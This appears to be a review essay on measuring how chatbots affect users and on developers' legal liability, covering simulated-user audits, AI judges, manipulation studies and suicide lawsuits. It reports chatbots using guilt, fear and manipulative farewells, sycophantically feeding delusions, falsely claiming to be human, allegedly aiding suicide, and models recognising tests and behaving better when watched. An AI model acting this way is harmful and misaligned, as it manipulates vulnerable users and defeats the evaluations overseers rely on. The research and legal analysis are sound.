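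Nine of the 13 characteristics made users more likely to write as if the chatbot had a mind. Attachment anxiety had the largest effect, adding 13.4 such messages per hundred. A sycophantic chatbot added only 1.0, which could be due to chance, even though the chatbot itself wrote far more often as if it had a mind. Taken at face value, this would mean that the tendency to see a mind in a chatbot comes almost entirely from the user.

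But the result depended heavily on which model played the user. Attachment anxiety added 24.0 messages in every hundred when Claude Haiku 5.5 played the part and 1.6 when GPT-6.1 Sol did. People also respond to a chatbot's manner more than these simulated users did. In the experiment by Kadambi and colleagues, warmth made a chatbot seem considerably more human, though they measured this with ratings, not with what people wrote. Yan and colleagues cite earlier work in which the AI's characteristics mattered much more to real people than to simulated ones, and warn that their method may exaggerate how much the user contributes. A language model told that it is anxious about relationships will act anxious, but it has no instruction to be charmed by the chatbot.

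Simulation is therefore poor evidence about what users contribute. It is much better evidence about the chatbot, because a chatbot that encourages a simulated manic user to quit their job has still written that advice. Researchers can reduce the problem by having several models play each user and reporting the results separately. They can also ask clinicians whether the conversations are believable. Clinicians rated 488 simulated exchanges for Weilnhammer and colleagues and found 80 per cent at least broadly plausible.

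A simulated user can be useful even when it is unrealistic, because the theory behind it is explicit. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) examines whether delusional spiraling, often blamed on poor reasoning, can happen without it. The simulated user updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires but doesn't know that the chatbot is sycophantic. Across 10,000 simulated conversations at each level of sycophancy, spirals into false belief became more common as sycophancy increased. Although no real person reasons like this, the simulation shows that, at least in principle, a user who wrongly trusts a chatbot can spiral without being lonely or reasoning badly.

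### Judges that err and models that notice

Most of these tests use a language model to grade the replies, and it will make mistakes. People disagree about such replies too. In the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues, the grading model's scores for single replies correlated at 0.49 with clinicians' scores, while two clinicians' scores correlated at only 0.41. The human graders' scores in the study by Kirgis and colleagues also correlated at 0.41. The grading model is thus about as good as one more clinician, but the low agreement among people suggests that a concerning reply is hard to define clearly.

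A judge's consistent mistakes matter more than its random ones, which tend to cancel out over hundreds of conversations. Suppose a judge rates "I'm always here for you" as manipulative when the user is lonely but as ordinary politeness when the user is cheerful. A chatbot that writes the same sentence to everyone will then look like Chatbot B. To catch this, researchers have to compare the judge's ratings with people's ratings separately for each type of user.

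A judge may also favour models from its own company. Weilnhammer and colleagues checked for this by retesting Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 as both user and judge. Claude's score rose from 1.02 to 1.9, still below the 3.02 that GPT-5 received in the original test. They conclude that favouritism does not explain Claude's lead. That is probably right, but the comparison mixes scores from two judges. Running all nine chatbots with the new judge would have settled the question.

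Models may also recognise a test and behave better than usual. Weilnhammer and colleagues found no conversation in which a chatbot recognised the audit, but they tested older models, and a model can notice a test without mentioning it. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that finding no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

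Testers can make their conversations harder for a chatbot to detect as tests by starting from real ones. *DelusionEval*, for example, is a public set of 725 anonymised excerpts for testing how chatbots behave in delusional conversations. Developers can also compare test results with measurements from live conversations. If a model never produces clingy replies in tests but often does in live conversations, the tests are failing, whether because the model detects them or because they are unrealistic.

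### How often a chatbot manipulates and how well it works

Manipulation that a test correctly identifies may not change anyone's mind. *CogManip* (2026) compares 13 models in 1,000 scenarios, using an AI judge to score 15 manipulative strategies. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored highest. More capable models may tend to manipulate more, since all four also rank high in general ability, but the equally capable GPT-5.4 scored lower. These scores measure propensity, or how often and how strongly a chatbot tries to manipulate. They don't measure efficacy, which is how much the attempts change people.

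For a single tactic, the average effect on users is roughly

chance that the tactic appears × change it causes when it appears

If one chatbot uses guilt in 30 per cent of conversations and moves people by 1 point each time, its average effect across all conversations is 0.3 points. If another spreads a convincing falsehood in 3 per cent of conversations and moves people by 20 points each time, its average effect is 0.6 points, twice as large even though its propensity to manipulate is a tenth of the first chatbot's.

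Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured both in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), using nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, and Google had already published some of the results in its safety documents for that model. The model tried to sway people on a public policy, an imaginary investment or a food supplement. The researchers randomly assigned people to a chatbot told to use manipulative tactics, a chatbot with the same hidden goal but no such instruction, or a set of one-sided information cards. Afterwards, people could act on their views, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

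In the policy experiments, 30.3 per cent of replies from the chatbot told to manipulate contained at least one manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8 per cent from the other chatbot. Both changed people's beliefs more than the cards did, but the researchers found no significant difference between the two chatbots' effects. On some measures in the other two subjects, the instruction to manipulate made the chatbot more effective, so results from one subject can't be assumed to apply to another.

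The chatbot that produced the 8.8 per cent figure still had a covert goal, so the figure doesn't measure unprompted behaviour either. A company that wants to know how its assistant behaves with ordinary users has to test it without a covert goal.

Akbulut and colleagues also found that appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's views, while casting doubt on their surroundings was associated with more. The researchers did not assign individual tactics at random, and the chatbot may have used guilt when someone was already resisting, so this result does not show that guilt backfires. Randomising one tactic at a time, as De Freitas and colleagues did with farewells, would avoid this problem.

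A high propensity to manipulate is a problem even when efficacy is low. Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulation wrongs people by trying to bypass their reasoning, whether or not it succeeds. Measuring propensity is also practical, because a developer can find and correct a guilt trip in a transcript before release, but can measure its effect only by exposing people to it.

### Checking the tests against people

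To validate a test, researchers would first have to show that its simulated users resemble real ones. Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative tactics in conversations with simulated users than in those with real people, probably because simulated users behave differently. A rate measured in simulation therefore shouldn't be read as a forecast of the rate with real users. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes a system in which experts check the scenarios, the simulated conversations and the judge's verdicts, but experts can only say whether a conversation looks right.

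Real conversations provide a better check. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, studied 114 chat histories donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI, excluding pure role play. They labelled 14 behaviours that may indicate overreliance, such as treating the companion as if it had a life of its own or letting it decide whether the user is "overthinking" a relationship. They kept these separate from 35 kinds of harm, including distress and loss of autonomy.

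At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63.2 per cent of the histories but in only 9.8 per cent of users' messages, and five histories contained about 60 per cent of the messages that showed them. A simulated user who leans on the chatbot in every message is therefore unlike most companion users, though it may resemble a few. Harm appeared in 12 histories, often alongside overreliance. This is partly a matter of definition, because the list of behaviours includes "emotional dependence" and the list of harms includes "dependency".

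Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether language models could find the 14 behaviours automatically, and at least one set-up worked satisfactorily for 12 of them. Real examples were far more common in the test than in ordinary chats, at one for every four other messages. If a detector found 90 of 100 real examples and wrongly flagged 10 of 400 other messages, 90 per cent of its flags would be right. But in 12,726 messages, users claimed only 16 times that nobody but their companion could meet their needs. At the same error rates, the detector would flag about 14 of those claims and 318 other messages. There would probably be fewer false alarms in practice, because half of the other messages in the test were deliberately difficult, but a company that acted on every flag could still interrupt many people for no reason.

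Researchers would then have to find out whether a chatbot's test scores predict what happens to its users. They would measure people's loneliness, attachment anxiety and existing beliefs, then randomly assign each person to one of many chatbots with different scores. With only two chatbots, any difference in outcome could come from something else about them, such as speed or intelligence. The trial would also need a neutral chatbot, a group with no chatbot and several months of follow-up. If people with high-scoring chatbots became no more dependent or misinformed than the other participants, the score would still describe the chatbot's conduct, but researchers should not use it to estimate harm.

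With people in crisis, researchers could instead give a randomly chosen half a safer version of a chatbot they already use before the other half gets it. Companies routinely release updates to some users before others, so they could run this comparison whenever they fix a fault found in tests with simulated users.

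## What the evidence implies for developers' responsibility

Judging a developer's responsibility for harm to a user means asking whether the chatbot contributed, whether the developer could have foreseen the harm and prevented it at little expense, and who should bear the loss. These questions can have different answers. Access to AI assistants probably made people in the trial by Zhao and colleagues slightly lonelier, but a developer could prevent that only by withdrawing a service people find useful, and few would blame it for not doing so. By contrast, the manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues studied took up about a minute of each participant's time, but a developer could replace them with "Goodbye and take care" at almost no expense.

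American lawyers often explain carelessness with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. A company is careless if it omits a precaution when

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss.

A hypothetical companion app has 10 million users, of whom 100,000 are vulnerable. Its false claims to have feelings cause a crisis in 1 in 10,000 of the vulnerable users each year, or 10 crises. If each crisis counts as a loss of $1 million, the expected loss is $10 million a year. Removing the claims would cost $2 million, so the company ought to do it. But if the other 9.9 million users would each lose a dollar's worth of enjoyment, the burden rises to $11.9 million, and the company is no longer careless by this formula. It might still be careless to keep the claims for users who show signs of crisis, since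 removing them only for those users would barely affect anyone else's enjoyment.

Courts seldom put figures into the formula, and people disagree about how to put a monetary value on a crisis, but it is still useful for sorting evidence. Experiments with randomised personas help to estimate *P*, while studies of what users value are relevant to *B*.

### Vulnerable users and careful developers

If users who are already ill, lonely or easily led are common enough to expect, their vulnerability is a reason for a developer to take more care, though the developer may cite it as a defence. The company in the example knows it has 100,000 vulnerable users, even though it can't identify them. OpenAI has estimated how many of its users show heightened attachment to ChatGPT.

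Under an old legal rule, a wrongdoer also takes the victim as found. A careless driver who hits a woman with brittle bones has to pay for all her fractures, including those a sturdier person would have escaped. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who shared his delusions with ChatGPT and says it drove him deeper into them. If a jury found that OpenAI was at fault and that ChatGPT had made his condition worse, his illness would not excuse the company from paying for the added harm.

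The rule doesn't establish fault, though. A careful driver owes the woman nothing, however badly she is hurt. A wrongdoer also doesn't have to pay for harm that would have happened anyway. In the invented table of personas near the start, a high-need user scored 40 for attachment with a neutral chatbot and 60 with a warm one. A developer at fault for the warmth would not be responsible for the first 40 points, but would be responsible for all 20 extra points, even though a low-need user would have gained only 6.

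A chatbot can also contribute to harm without anyone having done wrong. An honest, friendly persona may deepen the attachment of someone who then neglects their friends, and the developer may have had no way of knowing. American law generally requires fault for liability, but makers of defective products can be liable even if they took care. Much of the litigation therefore concerns whether a chatbot is a product. If it is, the injured person must still prove that it was defective and that the defect caused the injury.

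### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, its two founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024. In her complaint, she says he spent months talking to characters based on *Game of Thrones* and wrote that he couldn't go a day without one of them. She describes characters that stuttered, appeared to be typing and often insisted they were real people. Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* adds that the company had advertised "AI that feels alive". In Senate testimony, Garcia (2025) objected to chatbot memory that builds "a psychiatric profile of our kids".

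The defendants argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the claims, that the app was a service, and that they had no duty to prevent the death. Character.AI also said it had safety features for minors, including measures against conversations about self-harm, according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025).

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms, but not for claims about "ideas or expressions within the app". She also accepted that the company had a duty of care, because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the company could control.

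At this stage a judge has to assume that the facts in the complaint are true, so the order is not a finding that the app caused the death. But Conway wrote that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects". That is easy to follow for age checks, since an app that had kept a 14-year-old out could not have had those conversations with him. It is harder to follow for the characters' mannerisms. According to the complaint, a therapist who didn't know about the app had diagnosed the boy with anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media. Isolating the effect of the mannerisms would require knowing how he would have fared if the same characters had spoken plainly.

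A persona is also hard to classify as either design or expression, because a developer designs it but users encounter it as words. The steering vector in the Oxford and AISI trial was a design choice, but it only changed what the chatbot wrote.

Judge Conway allowed Character.AI to invoke its users' right to receive speech, but was not ready to decide that a chatbot's output is speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, the free-speech group FIRE calls her analysis of the issue cursory. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that early victories like this one may give plaintiffs false hope. AI Productivity reports that Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle similar suits over teenagers' mental health, and notes that a settlement sets no precedent.

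### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 after he died by suicide at 16. They allege that ChatGPT gave him practical help and offered to help him write a suicide note (Carrier Management, 2025). In *Raine v. OpenAI, First Amended Complaint*, they accuse the company of defective design and of failing to warn users, and they bring each claim under both negligence and strict product liability.

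Families in related cases say in their petition (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, San Francisco Superior Court, 2026) that ChatGPT's design fostered dependency through stored personal details, human-like empathy, sycophancy and round-the-clock availability. They call the human-like manner "deceptive and foreseeably harmful to vulnerable users".

In November 2025, OpenAI denied responsibility for Raine's suicide. It argued that he had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT, according to PC Gamer, and that he had told the chatbot a medication was making his depression worse, according to TechSpot. 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* quotes the filing, which attributes any causation to his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". OpenAI's terms forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm, and forbid minors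 from using it without a parent's consent. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that OpenAI also said ChatGPT had pointed him to sources of help more than 100 times and that he had disguised his intentions to get around its safeguards. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that he had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

These defences address different questions. His earlier suicidal thoughts and medication bear on causation. They make it more plausible that he would have died even without ChatGPT, but we would also expect to see them if ChatGPT led someone already at risk to suicide.

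The claim that the user misused the chatbot is relevant mainly to what OpenAI could foresee. It is a weak argument that nobody could have expected such use, because a company that forbids something in its terms has evidently thought of it. The argument that the user deliberately evaded the safeguards is better, since no safeguard stops everybody. Its strength depends on how much effort the evasion took, and the chat logs that would show this are under seal.

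The 100 referrals help both sides, because they show that OpenAI had taken a precaution but also suggest that its software had repeatedly detected danger in this boy's messages. A jury would then have to decide whether a system that had detected danger so often should have done more than repeat the referral.

After the family sued, OpenAI added parental controls and alerts for parents when a teenager may be in distress. The changes suggest that more protection was feasible, though not that it would have saved him. American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use later improvements to prove earlier carelessness, because that could discourage companies from making them.

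Other families say that the chatbot raised the subject itself. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) describes Mathias Habib, aged 15, who had used ChatGPT for schoolwork and photo captions. His father's suit alleges that after the boy mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, ChatGPT introduced dark existential ideas unprompted. If the logs confirm this, they would be better evidence that the chatbot contributed than logs in which the user leads throughout. They still would not show what else was happening in the boy's life.

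### The states' suits and the rulings so far

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026 (*Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global, LLC*), accusing it of deceptive trade practices and of creating a public nuisance, and seeking to hold its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Part of the complaint concerns ChatGPT's memory, which was on by default and which Florida says let the system simulate a "personal" connection.

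On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge as calling its products safe when they were harmful. The states also present sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that the company set out to manipulate users and make them dependent. The experiments can support part of this claim, since such behaviour does affect people, but evidence of the company's intent would have to come from its documents and training records.

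A deception claim needs different proof from a claim over a death. The state mainly has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead consumers, and it can usually do that without showing that ChatGPT caused any particular person's illness. Audits and studies of average effects are well suited to this kind of claim. If a company advertises a chatbot as safe for teenagers and its own tests show otherwise, a state can show that the advertisement was misleading without tracing the chatbot's effect on any one teenager.

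Most rulings so far have concerned whether and where cases may proceed. In February 2026, a San Francisco judge joined 12 suits against OpenAI, including the Raines', into a single proceeding. By December, it included 33 suits. OpenAI argues there that ChatGPT is a service, which would shield it from the stricter rules for products. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have typically treated software as a service, and predicts that the negligence claims will depend on causation and the facts of each case.

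In April 2026, a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to halt a separate suit over a murder and suicide. He reasoned, according to Daily Journal, that a failure to warn depends on the specific risks a company knew about, which may differ between self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI makes a related argument in a case over a mass shooting at Florida State University, saying it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A developer might therefore have strong reason to expect that some users will become suicidal but much less reason to expect a particular attack. None of these rulings decides whether a chatbot caused a death.

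### What three laws require someone to prove

Legislators can avoid some of these difficulties by regulating what a chatbot does, or what its operator discloses, instead of waiting for harm.

| Law | What it regulates | What someone has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5: manipulation | Behaviour and outcome | A manipulative or deceptive technique, a changed decision, and significant harm that occurred or was reasonably likely |
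| EU AI Act, Article 5: vulnerability | Behaviour and outcome | Exploitation of a listed vulnerability, distorted behaviour, and the same degree of harm |
| California's SB 243 | Disclosure and safety procedures | A breach and, for a private suit, an injury resulting from it |
| New York's AI companion law | Disclosure and safety procedures | A breach |

Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, sets the strictest test for causation. The technique must lead people to "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken", which is almost exactly a treatment effect. A regulator can rely on either the technique's objective or its effect, so it does not always have to prove intent. Because the article also covers effects on groups, a randomised experiment could supply much of the proof. The farewell experiments did not measure harm, so their evidence alone would probably not support a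 ban on those replies under Article 5.

The second prohibition covers vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The user's vulnerability is part of the offence, and a developer cannot use it as a defence. Loneliness is not on the list, although severe depression might count as a disability. A regulator would need evidence that the system exploits the vulnerability, and a test like the grid of chatbots and users could provide it.

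SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Operators must also have a published procedure for dealing with suicidal messages. At least every three hours, they must remind users known to be minors to take a break and tell them again that the chatbot is not human. People injured by a violation can sue.

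Such a plaintiff would have to show that the missing notice or procedure caused the injury, not just that the chatbot did. This could be difficult for a missing notice, since people in the Oxford and AISI trial became attached to chatbots they knew were AI.

New York's law took effect in November 2025. It requires a notice for both adults and minors at the start of a conversation (no more than once a day) and again every three hours. It also requires reasonable efforts to detect suicidal messages and refer the user to help. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day without proving that anyone was harmed. This makes the law easy to enforce, but a companion could display every notice on time and still tell its user that it exists only for them.

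### From an average effect to one person

In a civil case, a plaintiff usually has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury. A well-run experiment may establish an average effect beyond serious doubt without showing that the chatbot more likely than not caused any particular participant's injury.

The dependency profile in the Oxford and AISI trial is an example, leaving aside whether it amounts to an injury. About 26 in 100 people with a warm chatbot fitted the profile, compared with 21 in 100 with a cool one. If warmth never moves anyone out of the profile, then 21 of the 26 would have fitted it anyway, and warmth accounts for the other 5. The chance that warmth made the difference for any one of the 26, knowing nothing else about them, is therefore 5/26, about 19 per cent. At that probability, all 26 would lose in court, even though warmth would have added about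 50,000 cases among a million similar users.

But warmth may also keep some people out of the profile. Suppose it kept out 10 of the original 21 and pushed in 15 others. The total would still be 26 and the average effect would still be 5, but 15 of the 26, or 58 per cent, would be there because of warmth. All 26 would win, including the 11 whom warmth didn't affect. The trial can't distinguish these two cases, because each person had only one persona.

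An average effect near zero doesn't rule out a developer's responsibility either. The same trial found no detectable effect of persona on emotional health, but if a warm chatbot caused a crisis in one user in 10,000, a trial with 2,000 people would probably include no such case.

Courts therefore need evidence about the particular person as well. Medical records from before the first conversation help show what the person was like without the chatbot, and chat logs may show whether an idea first came from the person. A developer can also rerun the conversation with another version of the model to see whether a safer reply was available. That would be good evidence about the chatbot, but it can't show how the person would have responded to that reply.

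### Who should bear the cost

The case for putting the main duty on developers is that they choose the chatbot's persona and can change it for everyone at once, whereas each user would have to discover the risk separately. Developers can also run experiments that users can't. *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, by Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, describes a woman who used Claude for various tasks. When she asked for an essay, Claude added an acknowledgement to "my human romantic partner", which she had not requested. She took it as a confession of love, and a relationship followed, so both Claude's output and her interpretation contributed.

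Hiniker and colleagues want companies to stop optimising for engagement and to design for attachment only where it serves a user's specific goal. They also argue that companies can make money from chatbots that start quarrels, plead for care or keep people talking. Their examples come from interviews, chat logs and a researcher's attempts to provoke bad replies, so they show that such behaviour occurs, but not how common it is or whether companies intended it. Audits can measure how common it is, and experiments that randomise chatbot personas can show how much a change would help. The case for a developer's duty to remove such behaviour is strongest where it is false or coercive, because users would lose little that they would knowingly have chosen.

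Developers' responsibility is weaker where adults want the bond and understand what they are getting. Most participants in the Oxford and AISI trial enjoyed it, and many people who protested against the loss of GPT-4o said the choice should have been theirs. Someone who is housebound may reasonably prefer an affectionate chatbot to an evening alone, even at the risk of becoming attached. People often take greater risks for love, and a rule that made every chatbot cold would impose one group's idea of a good life on everybody else.

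This argument applies only to informed adults, so it does not cover Sewell Setzer or Adam Raine. It also can't justify a hidden purpose, since people can't agree to what they don't know about. And the wish for companionship may partly come from the product, since people who used a warm chatbot for a month were more inclined to seek AI companionship afterwards. To test the argument, researchers would have to follow adults who chose an AI companion knowing how it works, and ask them later, preferably after some time without it, whether they were glad they chose it. Withdrawal trials such as Zhao and colleagues' come closest, but they have mostly involved people who use AI for work.

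Under a shared duty, developers would be responsible for honesty, respecting a user's goodbye and responding to signs of crisis. Informed adults would be free to choose a warm persona and would be responsible for ordinary consequences, such as a neglected hobby. This division fits the evidence best if harm usually requires both a susceptible user and a chatbot that goes along with them. Experiments that vary the chatbot and measure users' dispositions beforehand have so far given mixed evidence on this.

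Many American states already let a jury reduce compensation by the injured person's share of the fault. A jury that assigns 30 per cent of the fault to a user is judging how badly each side behaved. It doesn't need to know what percentage of the harm each side caused, a figure Lewontin thought meaningless when causes act jointly.

There is also an argument for making the company pay even when it took reasonable care. In the invented app, compensation for all ten crises would come to $10 million a year, or one dollar per user. Without it, ten people would each bear a million-dollar loss. The argument holds only if someone can show which ten crises the chatbot caused.
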